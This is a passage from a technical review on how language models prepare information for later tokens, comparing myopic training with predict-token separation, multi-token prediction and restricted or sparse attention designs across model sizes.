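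Gradients can also stop between layers. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the layers form blocks of equal depth, and each block reads the output of the one below through a stop-gradient. Every block except the last has a small auxiliary network with its own loss, and the last uses the model's normal next-token loss. This lets different machines each train one block without waiting for gradients from the others.

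Training each block on its own loss removes a different kind of preparation than myopic training does. With 12 layers in four blocks, gradients from the first block's loss can still flow from *of* back to *Tower* within its three layers, so the block can learn to compute information at one position that is useful at later ones. The first block can't learn to compute something for the second block to use, whether at the same position or a later one. The two restrictions are similar only when every block is a single layer and the auxiliary networks do not look at other positions. In that case, gradients from the loss at a later position can't reach the computation that produced an earlier hidden state, although they can still adjust the earlier token's initial vector. With deeper blocks, a loss gap from blockwise training would be evidence about preparation across layers and would not carry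 over to myopic training.

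## Training that separates or strengthens preparation for later tokens

Blocking gradients between positions removes the training signal for preparing for later tokens. Other training methods support this preparation, either by giving it a separate stream of computation or by training the model to predict tokens further ahead. If preparation matters more in larger models, these methods should help large models more than small ones. The reported gains often grow with model size, but much of that growth has other explanations.

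### One stream for the state and one for the prediction

Monea and colleagues insert an extra token, which they call a predict token, after every token of the text. Every predict token is the same learned vector and contains no text. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, the model processes *The*, a predict token, *Eiffel*, a predict token, and so on. Each predict token has the same position number as the word before it. Both kinds of token pass through the same layers with the same parameters.

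Only the predict tokens make predictions. At position 10, the model computes hidden states for *of*. The predict token that follows attends to these states and those of the earlier words, and its final state gives the probabilities for the next token. The words' hidden states form the state stream, and the predict tokens' hidden states form the prediction stream. The state at *Tower* no longer has to turn into a prediction of *is*, so it can specialise in supplying information.

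An attention mask separates the streams. Every position can read all the words up to its own position, but it can read predict tokens only from the last 64 positions. The model then discards them, so any information it needs for longer must be in the state stream. Monea and colleagues tried several window lengths at 131 million parameters, and short, nonzero windows worked best. They also tried the reverse arrangement, which keeps the predict tokens for the whole text and makes the predictions at the words. It did worse at every window length and failed when the window was short.

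The separation is incomplete. The predict token after *Tower* reads the state at *Tower*, so the loss on *is* still trains that state. Words up to 64 positions later can also use what a predict token computed.

### What the separation is worth at each size

Monea and colleagues trained every model on the same 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They compared the separated design with an ordinary transformer and with two controls that also have predict tokens. The delayed-state control both predicts and stores long-term information at the predict tokens, so it has the extra computation but no separation. The double-memory control keeps both kinds of token readable for the whole text. The last column of the table below is calculated from the losses, and the others give the paper's figures or differences between them.

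| Parameters | Ordinary loss | Separated loss | Gain over ordinary | Gain over delayed state | Gain over double memory | Gain as a multiple of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53M | 3.107 | 3.065 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 1.2 |
| 131M | 2.858 | 2.810 | 0.048 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 1.3 |
| 379M | 2.648 | 2.591 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 1.5 |
| 831M | 2.537 | 2.470 | 0.067 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 1.8 |
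| 1.678B | 2.458 | 2.390 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 1.8 |

The last column gives an estimate of how much larger an ordinary transformer would have to be to match the separated one. Growing the ordinary model from 53 to 131 million parameters, a factor of 2.47, lowers its loss by 0.249 nats. If the loss falls steadily with the logarithm of size, a gain of 0.042 nats is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by 2.47^(0.042/0.249), or 1.17. Growing the model from 831 million to 1.678 billion parameters, a factor of 2.02, lowers the loss by only 0.079 nats, so the gain of 0.068 nats at the largest size is equivalent to multiplying the parameters by 2.02^(0.068/0.079), or 1.83. Part of the increase from 1.17 to 1.83 arises because extra parameters lower the loss less in larger models. Even a gain of 0.042 nats would have been equivalent to multiplying the parameters by 1.45 at the largest size.

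The figure of 1.83 is uncertain because it assumes that the loss keeps falling as fast beyond 1.678 billion parameters, the size of the largest ordinary model, as it did just below. All the models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had 377 tokens per parameter and the largest only 12. Having so little text for its size probably held back the largest ordinary model and made extra parameters look less useful than they are. If the text grew in proportion to the model, the same 0.068 nats would correspond to about 1.4 times the parameters under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

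Monea and colleagues used three random seeds for only one comparison, at 131 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, and found an average gain of 0.050 nats. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gain, but without repeated runs at other sizes, we can't tell how reliable its growth between sizes is. They also used the same learning rate at every size, which alone could widen the gap if it suited the large ordinary models less well than the large separated ones.

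Separation also takes more computation per token of text, from 1.72 times as much at the smallest size to 1.97 times at the largest. By the parameter conversion, the gain doesn't quite justify the extra computation even at 1.678 billion parameters. It does if the ordinary model is given more text instead, because at that size it needed 2.6 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. When each design used its best combination of size and text for a given compute budget, the ordinary transformer's loss was 0.045 nats lower at 1.6 × 10^19 operations and 0.003 nats lower at 1.2 × 10^20. The separated design overtook it at 2.1 × 10^20 operations, and its loss was 0.020 nats lower at the largest budget.

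### How much of the gain comes from separation

The separated design beats both controls at every size, so neither extra computation nor extra memory accounts for the whole gain. But its lead over the delayed-state control stays at about 0.02 nats, so the overall gain seems to grow because of the extra computation.

That lead does grow when measured in parameters. Based on the delayed-state control's own losses, it is equivalent to having 1.08 times the parameters at the smallest size and 1.19 times at the largest. Whether separation helps large models more therefore depends on the unit. The control is also imperfect, because its stored information benefits from the second pass of computation, whereas the separated model stores its information after only one. If that second pass helps storage more in larger models, the comparison could understate how much the benefit of separation grows with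 size.

Monea and colleagues also used gradients to test whether the two streams specialise. For a given position, they divided the size of the gradient from a loss *k* positions later by the size of the gradient from the immediate loss. In the separated model, this ratio was higher at the words than in an ordinary transformer at every distance up to 512 positions, and it was lower at the predict tokens. This would be expected if the words had specialised in preparation. However, the design favours this result, because the immediate loss reaches a word only through the predict token's attention. If this makes the immediate gradient smaller, the ratio rises even when the gradient from later losses is no larger.

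In a second test, Monea and colleagues measured how much the trained models rely on stored information by restricting the long-term memory to the last 64 positions. The separated model's loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the delayed-state control's, so the separated model depends more on what it stored far back in the text. Late in the documents, the ratio of these increases fell from about 2.0 at the smallest model size to 1.3 at the largest. If larger models had more trouble storing useful information without separation, one might have expected the ratio to rise.

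### Cheaper versions of the same idea

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, made the separation stricter. Their prediction stream reads the state stream at every layer but leaves nothing for later positions to read. In a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this lowered the loss from 2.896 to 2.867 nats. Adding a 64-position window, as in the original design, lowered it further to 2.863.

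That is a total gain of 0.033 nats, about half of what Monea and colleagues found at similar sizes. The experiments differ in data, architecture and training length, and Langford and colleagues used a newer type of optimizer. So the gain probably depends on how good the ordinary model already is.

Langford and colleagues also found that the prediction stream provides most of its benefit quickly. When they trained an ordinary transformer for 42.5% of the run and then added the stream, they got 94% of the gain. Adding it after 75% of the run gave 71%. Compared with an ordinary model trained on more text to use the same number of operations, the fully separated run was 0.006 nats worse, while the runs that switched partway were 0.005 to 0.009 nats better. These differences are small and come from one model size with one main seed. The study also had no control with the same extra computation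 but no separation.

Extra computation can help even if the main stream still both predicts the next token and prepares for later ones. In *Decode-Branch Transformers*, Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026) add a second stream to a complete language model. The added stream reads the original stream's memory but doesn't write to it. The original stream still makes its own prediction, which always receives at least half the weight in the final prediction. The combined model had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer at every size tested, both in dense models and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Since the original stream still has to predict, freeing it from that job can't be the only reason such designs work.

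### Why a gain from separation is not the cost of myopia

If the gain from separation grew with model size after subtracting the effect of extra computation, the natural explanation would be that preparing for later tokens and making the current prediction interfere with each other more in larger models. That would fit the growing gap between myopic and ordinary Pythia models. But separation makes it easier to prepare without hurting the current prediction, while myopic training removes the incentive to prepare.

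In the sum-of-sines task, making the current prediction and preparing for later ones hardly competed, so a separate stream for preparation would have improved almost nothing, yet myopic training ruined performance. In other tasks, the two jobs might interfere badly while most of what the model prepares has little value. Separating them would then help, and forbidding preparation would do little harm.

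An experiment could combine the two changes by blocking gradients from later positions in a separated model, while still letting each predict token train the state of its own word. Preparation hardly competes with the current prediction in this design, so the myopic version would gain little accuracy to offset its losses. The gap between versions trained with and without the block would then mostly measure the value of the missing preparation. Running this at the three smallest sizes would take fairly little compute and would teach us more about myopic training than another comparison between separated and ordinary models.

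### When predicting the next token gives too little reason to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that ordinary next-token training can be too short-sighted. As Monea and colleagues summarise the paper, it can fail on planning tasks in which one step is hard and the rest are easy.

For example, suppose a model must write out the route through a maze one square at a time. Five corridors lead from the entrance, none of them branches, and only one reaches the exit. The first step requires planning, because the model must work out which corridor reaches the exit. After that, it only has to follow the corridor. During training, the model sees the correct earlier steps, even if it would have chosen the wrong corridor itself. It can therefore learn to predict every later step almost perfectly without learning to choose the right corridor.

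Gradients between positions don't solve this, because the later predictions are already easy and their losses don't reward working out the right corridor in advance. Only the loss on the first step rewards planning, and myopic training keeps that loss. The argument is about what the model has to predict, so it is no reason to expect myopic training to do worse than ordinary training on such a maze.

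With multi-token prediction, the model at the entrance must also predict the second, third and fourth steps, without seeing the first. These steps all depend on the choice of corridor, so a wrong choice affects several losses. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) calculate the resulting weights. With *n* predicted tokens, a hard choice that determines what follows gets a weight of *n*(*n* + 1)/2, while an inconsequential step gets *n*. For four tokens the weights are 10 and 4, whereas next-token training gives both a weight of 1.

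### Multi-token prediction at different sizes

In their design, a shared stack of layers feeds several output heads, each with a transformer layer of its own. One head predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, a model with four heads has to predict *the*, *city*, *of* and *Paris* from the token *in* at position 7. Information about the tower's location is therefore immediately useful at that position, even though it may not help to predict *the*. After training, developers can discard the extra heads and use the model normally.

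Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes on at least 91 billion tokens of code. The table shows the percentage of short programming problems the models solved on the first attempt in two test sets, MBPP and HumanEval.

| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3B | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6B | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
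| 1.3B | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3B | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7B | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13B | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Predicting four tokens hurt the two smallest models and helped the largest ones. But the small models may have done worse because they lost layers. To keep the number of parameters equal, Gloeckle and colleagues removed one shared layer for each extra head. With four heads, the path to the next-token prediction is three layers shorter, which matters more in a small model because it usually has fewer layers to begin with. Above the two smallest sizes, the benefit did not grow steadily, with relative improvements on MBPP of 9% at 1.3 billion parameters, 14% at 3 billion, 9% at 6.7 billion and 17% at 13 billion.

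The benefit didn't extend to every task. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary language did no better on multiple-choice tests when they predicted two tokens, and somewhat worse when they predicted four. On school mathematics problems, predicting two tokens helped after 200 billion training tokens but hurt after 500 billion.

In one experiment, the benefit of two-token prediction shrank as models grew. Gloeckle and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented two-token name that had appeared earlier, a task that induction heads perform. Two-token prediction helped a great deal in models with up to 30 million parameters, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into vectors and back, but it didn't help in models with 100 million or more. They suggest that the extra target helps a model learn to pass information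 between positions, but hinders it once it has learned this, because completing the name is then an ordinary next-token problem. When they switched to a training mix that was mostly books, ordinary training produced the ability earlier, and the advantage disappeared except in the smallest models.

A larger gain from multi-token prediction may mean that next-token training hasn't yet taught the model something it is now able to learn, rather than that the model relies more on preparation. A large model might have learned to prepare so well that multi-token prediction adds nothing, yet it would lose a great deal if training blocked preparation.

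### Later studies and large production models

Several later studies also find that small models struggle to predict further ahead. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025), predicting three tokens at a time made small models worse at generating sequences from an artificial grammar, whereas reading groups of three tokens as input helped at every size. *KORMo* (2025), which presents a Korean language model, compared next-token and multi-token prediction on 60 billion tokens of English text. Next-token prediction did better, so the team kept it, but they noted that large developers train on trillions of tokens.

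*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) attributes such results to the difficulty of predicting later tokens. In a model with 16 million parameters and 16 prediction heads, the heads that predicted more distant tokens had higher losses, which also fell more slowly. The paper instead proposes training the model to predict only the order in which upcoming tokens will appear, which gave a lower auxiliary loss.

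The task may also get easier with size for reasons unrelated to preparation. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) reports that larger models are better at predicting the token after next even when trained only to predict the next token. The paper attributes this to larger models concentrating their probability on fewer possible next tokens, which leaves fewer continuations to consider.

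The extra targets can also interfere with the main one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) splits the gradient from an extra head into two parts. Suppose the model is at *city* in the phrase *city of Paris* and has to predict *Paris*, the token after next. One part of the gradient pulls this early prediction towards the one the model makes a position later, after seeing *of*. The other part comes from the difference between that later prediction and the actual token. Much of this second part is noise, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several plausible words a writer will choose.

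The pull towards the model's own later prediction weakens as the early guess improves, but the noise from the randomness of real text remains. Teoh reports that this noise interferes more as models grow from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Removing it from the gradient that reaches the shared layers improved next-token prediction at every size. Both versions compared used multi-token prediction, so the result doesn't show how either compares with next-token training alone. *LightMTP* (2026) has the model predict a summary of its own future hidden states instead of distant words. This made next-token prediction slightly worse, but by less than the usual forms of multi-token prediction did.

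These results are compatible with those of Gloeckle and colleagues, who measured whether a model could write working programs. A model can get slightly worse at predicting the average token and better at the few choices that decide whether a program runs, so the gains in the programming table can't be converted into nats or into a compute multiplier for myopic training.

Large developers have adopted the method anyway. Teoh names DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as models trained with it. Developers use it for speed as well as better performance. The extra heads can predict several tokens at once for the next-token head to check, which made a 7-billion-parameter model about three times faster at writing code in Gloeckle and colleagues' tests. Speed alone could justify the method, so its popularity is weak evidence that large models benefit from more preparation.

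In *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026) begin training by averaging groups of neighbouring tokens and having the model predict all the tokens in the next group, in any order, then switch to ordinary training. At equal compute and 20,000 training steps, this lowered the loss by 0.070 nats at 270 million parameters, 0.076 at 600 million and 0.132 at 3 billion. But grouping also lets the model train on more text, 105 billion tokens instead of 42 billion. An ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on 105 billion tokens reached a lower loss than the new method (2.640 nats compared with 2.676), though the ordinary model used 2.5 times as much compute. The method saves compute, but its advantage, which grows with model size, could come entirely from the additional text rather than from predicting further ahead.

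Multi-token prediction could also make up for some of what myopic training removes. With gradients between positions blocked, training a model to predict four tokens ahead would still encourage it to work out at *in* that the tower is in Paris, though not at *Tower*, where *Paris* is eight tokens away. No published experiment seems to combine the two methods, so it is unknown how much of the myopia gap this would close, or whether it would close more in large models than in small ones.

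## Limits on what the model can attend to, at different sizes

With full attention, a model compares every position in a text with all the positions before it. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the comparisons, so many developers limit what each position can attend to. Researchers have compared restricted models with full-attention models of up to 14 billion parameters, five times the size of the largest myopic model. The best restrictions barely change the average loss at any of these sizes, but restrictions can still hurt performance on tasks that depend on distant text. Even a harmless restriction provides little evidence about myopic training, because restricted models still learn to prepare for later tokens.

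### How windows pass information along

Sliding windows in successive layers can carry information further than a single window reaches. With a window of 512 tokens, each position attends to itself and the 511 positions before it, so after 24 layers a hidden state can contain information from 24 × 511 = 12,264 positions back.

Information from that far away arrives only in later layers, though. If a document names its author at the start and mentions her again 2,000 tokens later, her name needs at least four layers to get there, passing through three positions in between. From 12,000 tokens back, it would need all 24 layers, leaving almost no computation for using it. With full attention, the name could arrive in the first layer, leaving 23 more to work on it. Larger models usually have more layers, so the same window reaches further in them. If restricting attention harms larger models less,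 that may be just because of the extra depth.

The text at those three stops may be about something else, such as a budget. If so, carrying the author's name through them is pure pre-caching, because it reduces only the loss 2,000 tokens later. In a full-attention model, the later position can attend directly to the name where it first appeared.

### Mixtures, selection and summaries

Because relaying information between windows is slow, many designs with windowed attention keep some layers of full attention. Google's Gemma 3 does this, and Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) alternated full and windowed layers in the models they trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. A full layer can move information across the whole text in a single step, while the windowed layers save computation.

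Other designs select which tokens each position attends to. Moonshot AI's MoBA divides the earlier tokens into blocks and averages the keys in each. A query attends only to the blocks whose average keys match it best. In DeepSeek's sparse attention (DSA), a small network scores every earlier token against the query, and the main attention uses only the highest-scoring tokens. In both designs, a position can attend directly to a distant token if it is selected.

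Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CoWindow Attention*, avoid having to select distant tokens by dividing them among the attention heads. All heads attend to the start of the text and roughly the last thousand tokens, and each of eight groups of heads also attends to a different eighth of the tokens in between. In a text of 32,768 tokens, each head attends to only 4,992 (15%), but together the heads cover the whole text.

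The same team also developed a design that barely restricts attention. *MassAlloc Attention* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still computes the match between each query and every earlier key, then skips the remaining work for blocks of tokens that would receive a negligible share of the attention.

A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the past instead of separate keys and values for every token. In a simple version called lightning attention, the summary is a square table of numbers, *S*, which the layer updates at each position *t*:

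*S*ₜ = γ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

Here *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ are the key and value at position *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older entries fade. To read the table, the layer multiplies it by the current query. The result is a sum of the values so far, each weighted by how well its key matches the query and by how much it has faded. Among newer versions, Mamba-2 makes the rate of fading depend on the text, and Gated DeltaNet also erases what the table held under a key before writing a new value there.

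If keys and values have 64 numbers each, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, however long the text is. Full attention stores 128 numbers for every token, or about 2.1 million after 16,384 tokens. The table can't keep everything, and what it keeps depends on what the layer wrote before any later query existed. So recurrent layers seem to depend on preparation even more than windows do.

### Comparisons at several sizes

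Qiao and colleagues compared full attention with six mixed designs. Three alternated full-attention layers with layers that attended only to windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and three alternated full-attention layers with recurrent layers. They fitted a scaling law for each design to models of three sizes, checked it at a fourth, and used it to predict the loss at 477 million parameters. At that size they trained only the full-attention model and the mixed design with 128-token windows.

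On ordinary web text, the loss curves of all seven designs nearly coincided. The designs differed on LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that a reference model predicts much better when given distant text. With little training, some mixtures were far behind full attention, especially the one with 2,048-token windows, but training on more text mostly closed the gap. This trend is over the amount of training text, not model size. The scaling formula also leaves out a floor on the loss, so it is poorly suited to detecting a gap that would remain however large the models became.

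Qiao and colleagues tested which layers carried the distant information by taking trained models with 104 million parameters and limiting one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made predictions on long texts much worse. Limiting the others made little difference, even when they were recurrent layers that could in principle summarise the whole text. The researchers also hid a fact in a long text and checked after each layer whether it could be read from the last token's hidden state. In the mixtures, the information appeared almost entirely at full-attention layers in the middle of the stack. So these mixtures seem to match full attention on long texts because half their layers still use it.

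The models with the largest windows were the slowest to catch up, which Qiao and colleagues call large-window laziness. A big window already contains most of what helps with the next token, so learning to retrieve text from further back reduces the loss only a little. With a small window, more of the useful text lies outside it, so the full-attention layers learn retrieval sooner. Restricting attention in some layers can therefore improve the training signal for the unrestricted ones.

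*Every Attention Matters* (2025), which describes the Ring-linear models, compares full attention with mixtures that have one full-attention layer after every few layers of linear attention, the basic recurrent design. At equal compute, the mixtures had a lower training loss throughout, and when compute was high, a model with only one full-attention layer in eight did well. Because the comparison is at equal compute, it doesn't show that a mixture beats a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same text. Models with linear attention alone were worse at retrieving information.

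Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, offer an explanation for this weakness. Ordinary attention gives each earlier value a weight of e^*x*, where *x* measures how well its key matches the query, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The whole procedure is called softmax. Since

e^*x* = 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + …,

one can rewrite softmax attention as a sum of infinitely many recurrent layers, of which linear attention keeps only the one for *x*. The others need much bigger tables. With keys and values of 64 numbers, the table for *x*² has about 262,000 numbers and the one for *x*³ has nearly 17 million. In their experiments, a sum of terms up to *x*¹⁰ performed almost exactly like softmax, while every form of linear attention they tried had a clearly higher loss.

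Mongaras and Larson also trained models with 300 million and 2 billion parameters, comparing softmax with versions that keep the exponential and replace only the rescaling step. The better of these matched softmax at both sizes, although the team cut some runs short. Because the versions tested keep the exponential, the results don't show how the performance gap between linear attention and softmax changes with size.

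The two studies by Shi and colleagues cover the widest range of large models. In both, the team trained models with full attention, MoBA, DSA or its own design at five sizes, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each run had a main phase on texts of 4,096 tokens and a shorter phase on texts of 32,768. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so at a perplexity of 8, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.001 nats.

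At 14 billion parameters, CoWindow matched the perplexity of full attention after the main training phase and was within 0.01 of it after the second, where it used 28.5% fewer operations. MassAlloc was within 0.001 after both phases and used 23.1% fewer operations in the second. Both designs also stayed close to full attention at the smaller sizes, with no sign that the gap grows or shrinks with model size. The researchers trained each model only once, though, so they would probably have missed a trend of a few thousandths of a nat.

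Concentrating attention on fewer tokens can even help. In *Learning to Focus*, Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) let every position attend to all earlier tokens but sharpened the attention weights, so that the best-matching tokens received a larger share. Their models had a lower loss than standard transformers at all six sizes, and the advantage grew with size. At 2.7 billion parameters, the advantage also grew with longer training.

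| Compared with full attention | Parameters | Training tokens | Text length | Gap as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures with windows or recurrent layers (Qiao and colleagues) | 15M to 477M | 100 to 1,000 per parameter | about 16,000 | none visible in average loss |
| CoWindow (Shi and colleagues) | 0.6B to 14B | 13.5B to 332B | 4,096, then 32,768 | stays near zero |
| MassAlloc (Shi and colleagues) | 0.6B to 14B | 13.5B to 332B | 4,096, then 32,768 | stays near zero |
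| Sharpened attention (Ram and colleagues) | 0.4B to 9.5B | 26B | 2,048 | full attention falls further behind |

The designs in this table restrict attention only mildly. The mixtures keep some layers with full attention, and in the other three designs at least one head can still attend directly to any given earlier token. None of these studies trained models with only windowed attention at several model sizes, so they don't show what happens when a language model has to relay all information from outside the window through intermediate tokens.

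### Why the average loss can hide the damage

Much of what helps predict a token is in the text just before it. In Wu and colleagues' 64-token texts, access to earlier tokens lowered the loss from 5.33 to 3.28 nats. A 128-token attention window would have preserved all of that benefit, because it is longer than the texts.

Suppose that one token in 200 depends on something thousands of tokens back, and that restricting attention adds 1 nat to the loss on each of those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.005 nats, less than imperfect tuning can add. But when the correct next token is a name or number from far back, the model gives it little more than a third of the probability it would have had without the restriction.

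Tasks with several steps magnify such errors. If a question requires ten facts from different parts of a long document and the model finds each one 99% of the time, it finds all ten about 90% of the time, assuming independent errors. At 95% per fact, that drops to about 60%.

The damage can be uneven, as test scores for the 14-billion-parameter models in the CoWindow study show. Retrieval here means the average score on RULER, a set of tests on long texts.

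| Test | Full | CoWindow | DSA | MoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, average | 72.3 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 70.6 |
| School mathematics | 90.3 | 90.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 62.5 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 39.0 |
| Retrieval, 32,000 tokens | 89.4 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| Retrieval, 128,000 tokens | 65.8 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 61.5 |

MoBA scores slightly higher than full attention on school mathematics but 23 points lower on competition mathematics. Tests with only the easier problems would not have shown this deficit.

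The deficit may not come mainly from reading too few tokens. In the long-text phase of the CoWindow study, a MoBA query could read 5,120 tokens and a DSA query 1,248. In the MassAlloc study, Shi and colleagues cut these budgets to 1,024 and 256, yet the competition mathematics scores fell only to 38.7 for MoBA and 53.2 for DSA. If a fivefold cut makes so little difference, something else probably explains most of the gap to full attention. The models may have had trouble learning to select the right tokens, or the cause may be how the designs organise their heads, since each kept its own arrangement of keys and values. The team was also comparing its own designs with competitors, and it published these scores only for the largest size, so they don't show whether the deficit grows with model size.

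### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, released its M2 model in October 2025 with full attention in every layer, although it had previously used a mixture of full and efficient attention. The model has 62 layers and 229.9 billion parameters, of which it uses 9.8 billion for each token (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*). Because so many people asked about the change, the head of pre-training explained it publicly in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (Sun). In a version of the same account, MiniMax (2025) concluded that in a real industrial system, efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it can definitively beat full attention.

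The main quality problem was with multi-hop reasoning, which means connecting separate clues in a long text. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the designs MiniMax tested for M2 that use less compute severely damaged this ability. MiniMax says its small models with mixed attention looked as good as those with full attention on the usual benchmarks, and the weakness became obvious only at a larger scale.

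This is the best-known case of a deficit that small tests missed, but it doesn't show that the harm from a given restriction grows with parameter count. If a small model can't do multi-hop reasoning even with full attention, restricting its attention can't lower its scores on such tasks. Once models are capable enough to attempt them, a weakness that was always there starts to affect the scores, much as the multiplication gap appeared only on problems that one of the two models could solve. Either way, tests on small models falsely reassure developers.

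MiniMax was also judging a whole system, including the quality of the available software as well as the model. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), whose team builds mixed models, objected to readers who took MiniMax's account as proof that efficient attention was dead. MiniMax had written that it was still working on efficient attention, and VentureBeat reports that it chose sparse attention for its next series, M3.

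Other developers have put restricted attention into large models. DeepSeek uses sparse attention (DSA) in its V3.2 model, and Moonshot's Kimi Linear mixes recurrent layers with full-attention layers. These decisions are weak evidence that the restrictions do no harm, because developers can use the saved computation for a larger model or more training text. A restriction may therefore be worth adopting even if it makes a model of the same size somewhat worse.

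### Longer texts and larger models are different tests

A 4,096-token attention window covers all of a 4,096-token text but leaves out 97% of a 128,000-token one. Whether restricting attention reduces performance more in models with more parameters is therefore a separate question from whether it does so on longer texts.

Shi and colleagues varied both model size and the limits on attention in a recall task. Small models read 256 random pairs of tokens and later had to give the partner of each. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the restricted designs could read everything, and in the wider models they all scored close to full attention. With texts of 8,192 tokens, they could read at most 1,920 tokens per query. At the largest width, full attention and CoWindow both got 90% right, while DSA got 54%, MoBA 50% and a sliding window 5%. Making the models wider raised some of these scores but did not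 close the gap with full attention over the tested range.

Another experiment tested whether CoWindow's result depends on covering the whole text. Accuracy on the longest texts was 21% when all eight groups of heads read the same eighth of the distant past, 33% when the groups together covered a quarter, and 52% when they covered half. Each head read equally wide windows in every version, so direct access to the right token seems to have made the difference.

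The pattern is less regular in full-size language models. At 14 billion parameters, MoBA trailed full attention in retrieval by 2.3 points at 32,000 tokens and 4.3 at 128,000, while DSA trailed by 1.8 at both lengths. All the models, including the one with full attention, had trained on texts of at most 32,768 tokens and did much worse at 128,000.

Developers tend to increase text length and model size together. A study that enlarges the model but keeps texts at 4,096 tokens could find the same performance gap between restricted and full attention at every size, even if that gap widens in the models companies deploy.

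### What cheap restrictions say about myopic training

Myopic training blocks gradients between positions, but the language models compared here were trained with gradients flowing between all positions connected by attention, except through the negligible links that MassAlloc skips. Their results therefore show how well a model can do with fewer connections when training still rewards earlier positions for preparing information that later ones can use. A small loss gap in these models is not evidence that myopic training would also raise loss only slightly.

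Restricting attention might even make myopic training hurt the model more. A myopic model with full attention can attend directly to the author's name where it first appeared. If the model has only windowed attention, the name has to pass through positions where it doesn't help predict the next token, and myopic training gives those positions no direct reason to keep it. Some of that information might survive as breadcrumbs, or because keeping names is useful at similar positions in other texts. Otherwise the model's useful memory would shrink towards the length of a single window, even if its layers could in principle reach 12,264 positions back.

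The simplest place to block the gradient in a recurrent layer is *S*ₜ₋₁, the table carried over from the previous position. The layer's write at position *t* then gets a training signal only from the read at that same position. This matches the stricter gradient block that Rofin and colleagues used, and the layer would learn poorly what to store for later positions.

Training windowed and full-attention models with and without the gradient block would directly test whether the relays depend on preparation. If the myopia gap were much larger with windows, and larger still with shorter ones, that would confirm that they do. Running the test at several depths would also help separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more layers to relay through.

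Results from MassAlloc hint at how such a test might turn out. In texts of 32,768 tokens, a query can read about 16,000 positions on average, and MassAlloc does the full backward computation for only about 1,060 of them. The gradients at the queries, keys and values still differed from the exact ones by less than 0.4% on average. So about 94% of the gradient links between positions contribute almost nothing to the gradients in a model of this kind. Myopic training would also block the other 6%, which carry almost all of the signal for preparation.

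## Signs of preparation inside trained models of different sizes

The largest myopic model has 2.8 billion parameters, but researchers can look for preparation in ordinary models hundreds of times bigger. They read upcoming words from hidden states, change those states to see which later words change, and test whether a model answers better after a row of meaningless dots. Many of these signs of preparation become more common in larger models. But some could also appear in a myopic model, and none measures how much worse a model would predict if training blocked preparation.

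### Reading later words from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, predicts the tokens the model outputs after the next one. At some layers, the accuracy exceeded 48%.

If a probe recovers *Paris* from the hidden state at *Tower*, the result is consistent with breadcrumbs as well as pre-caching, because *in Paris* can also follow *Tower* directly. The continuation may even be so predictable that the probe needs very little information to recover it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although the task requires no planning.

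To find out what such probes pick up, Rofin and colleagues examined Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. Retraining it to separate the direct gradient from the pre-cached one would have been too expensive, so they estimated the ratio of the two from the finished model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They removed one feature at a time from the hidden state at one position and measured how much each prediction changed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and increases as they move apart. For each feature they calculated

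Q = (total change in all predictions after the next one) / (change in the next prediction).

If removing a feature at *Tower* changes the prediction of *is* by 0.02 nats and the seven predictions after it by 0.10 nats in total, Q is 5.

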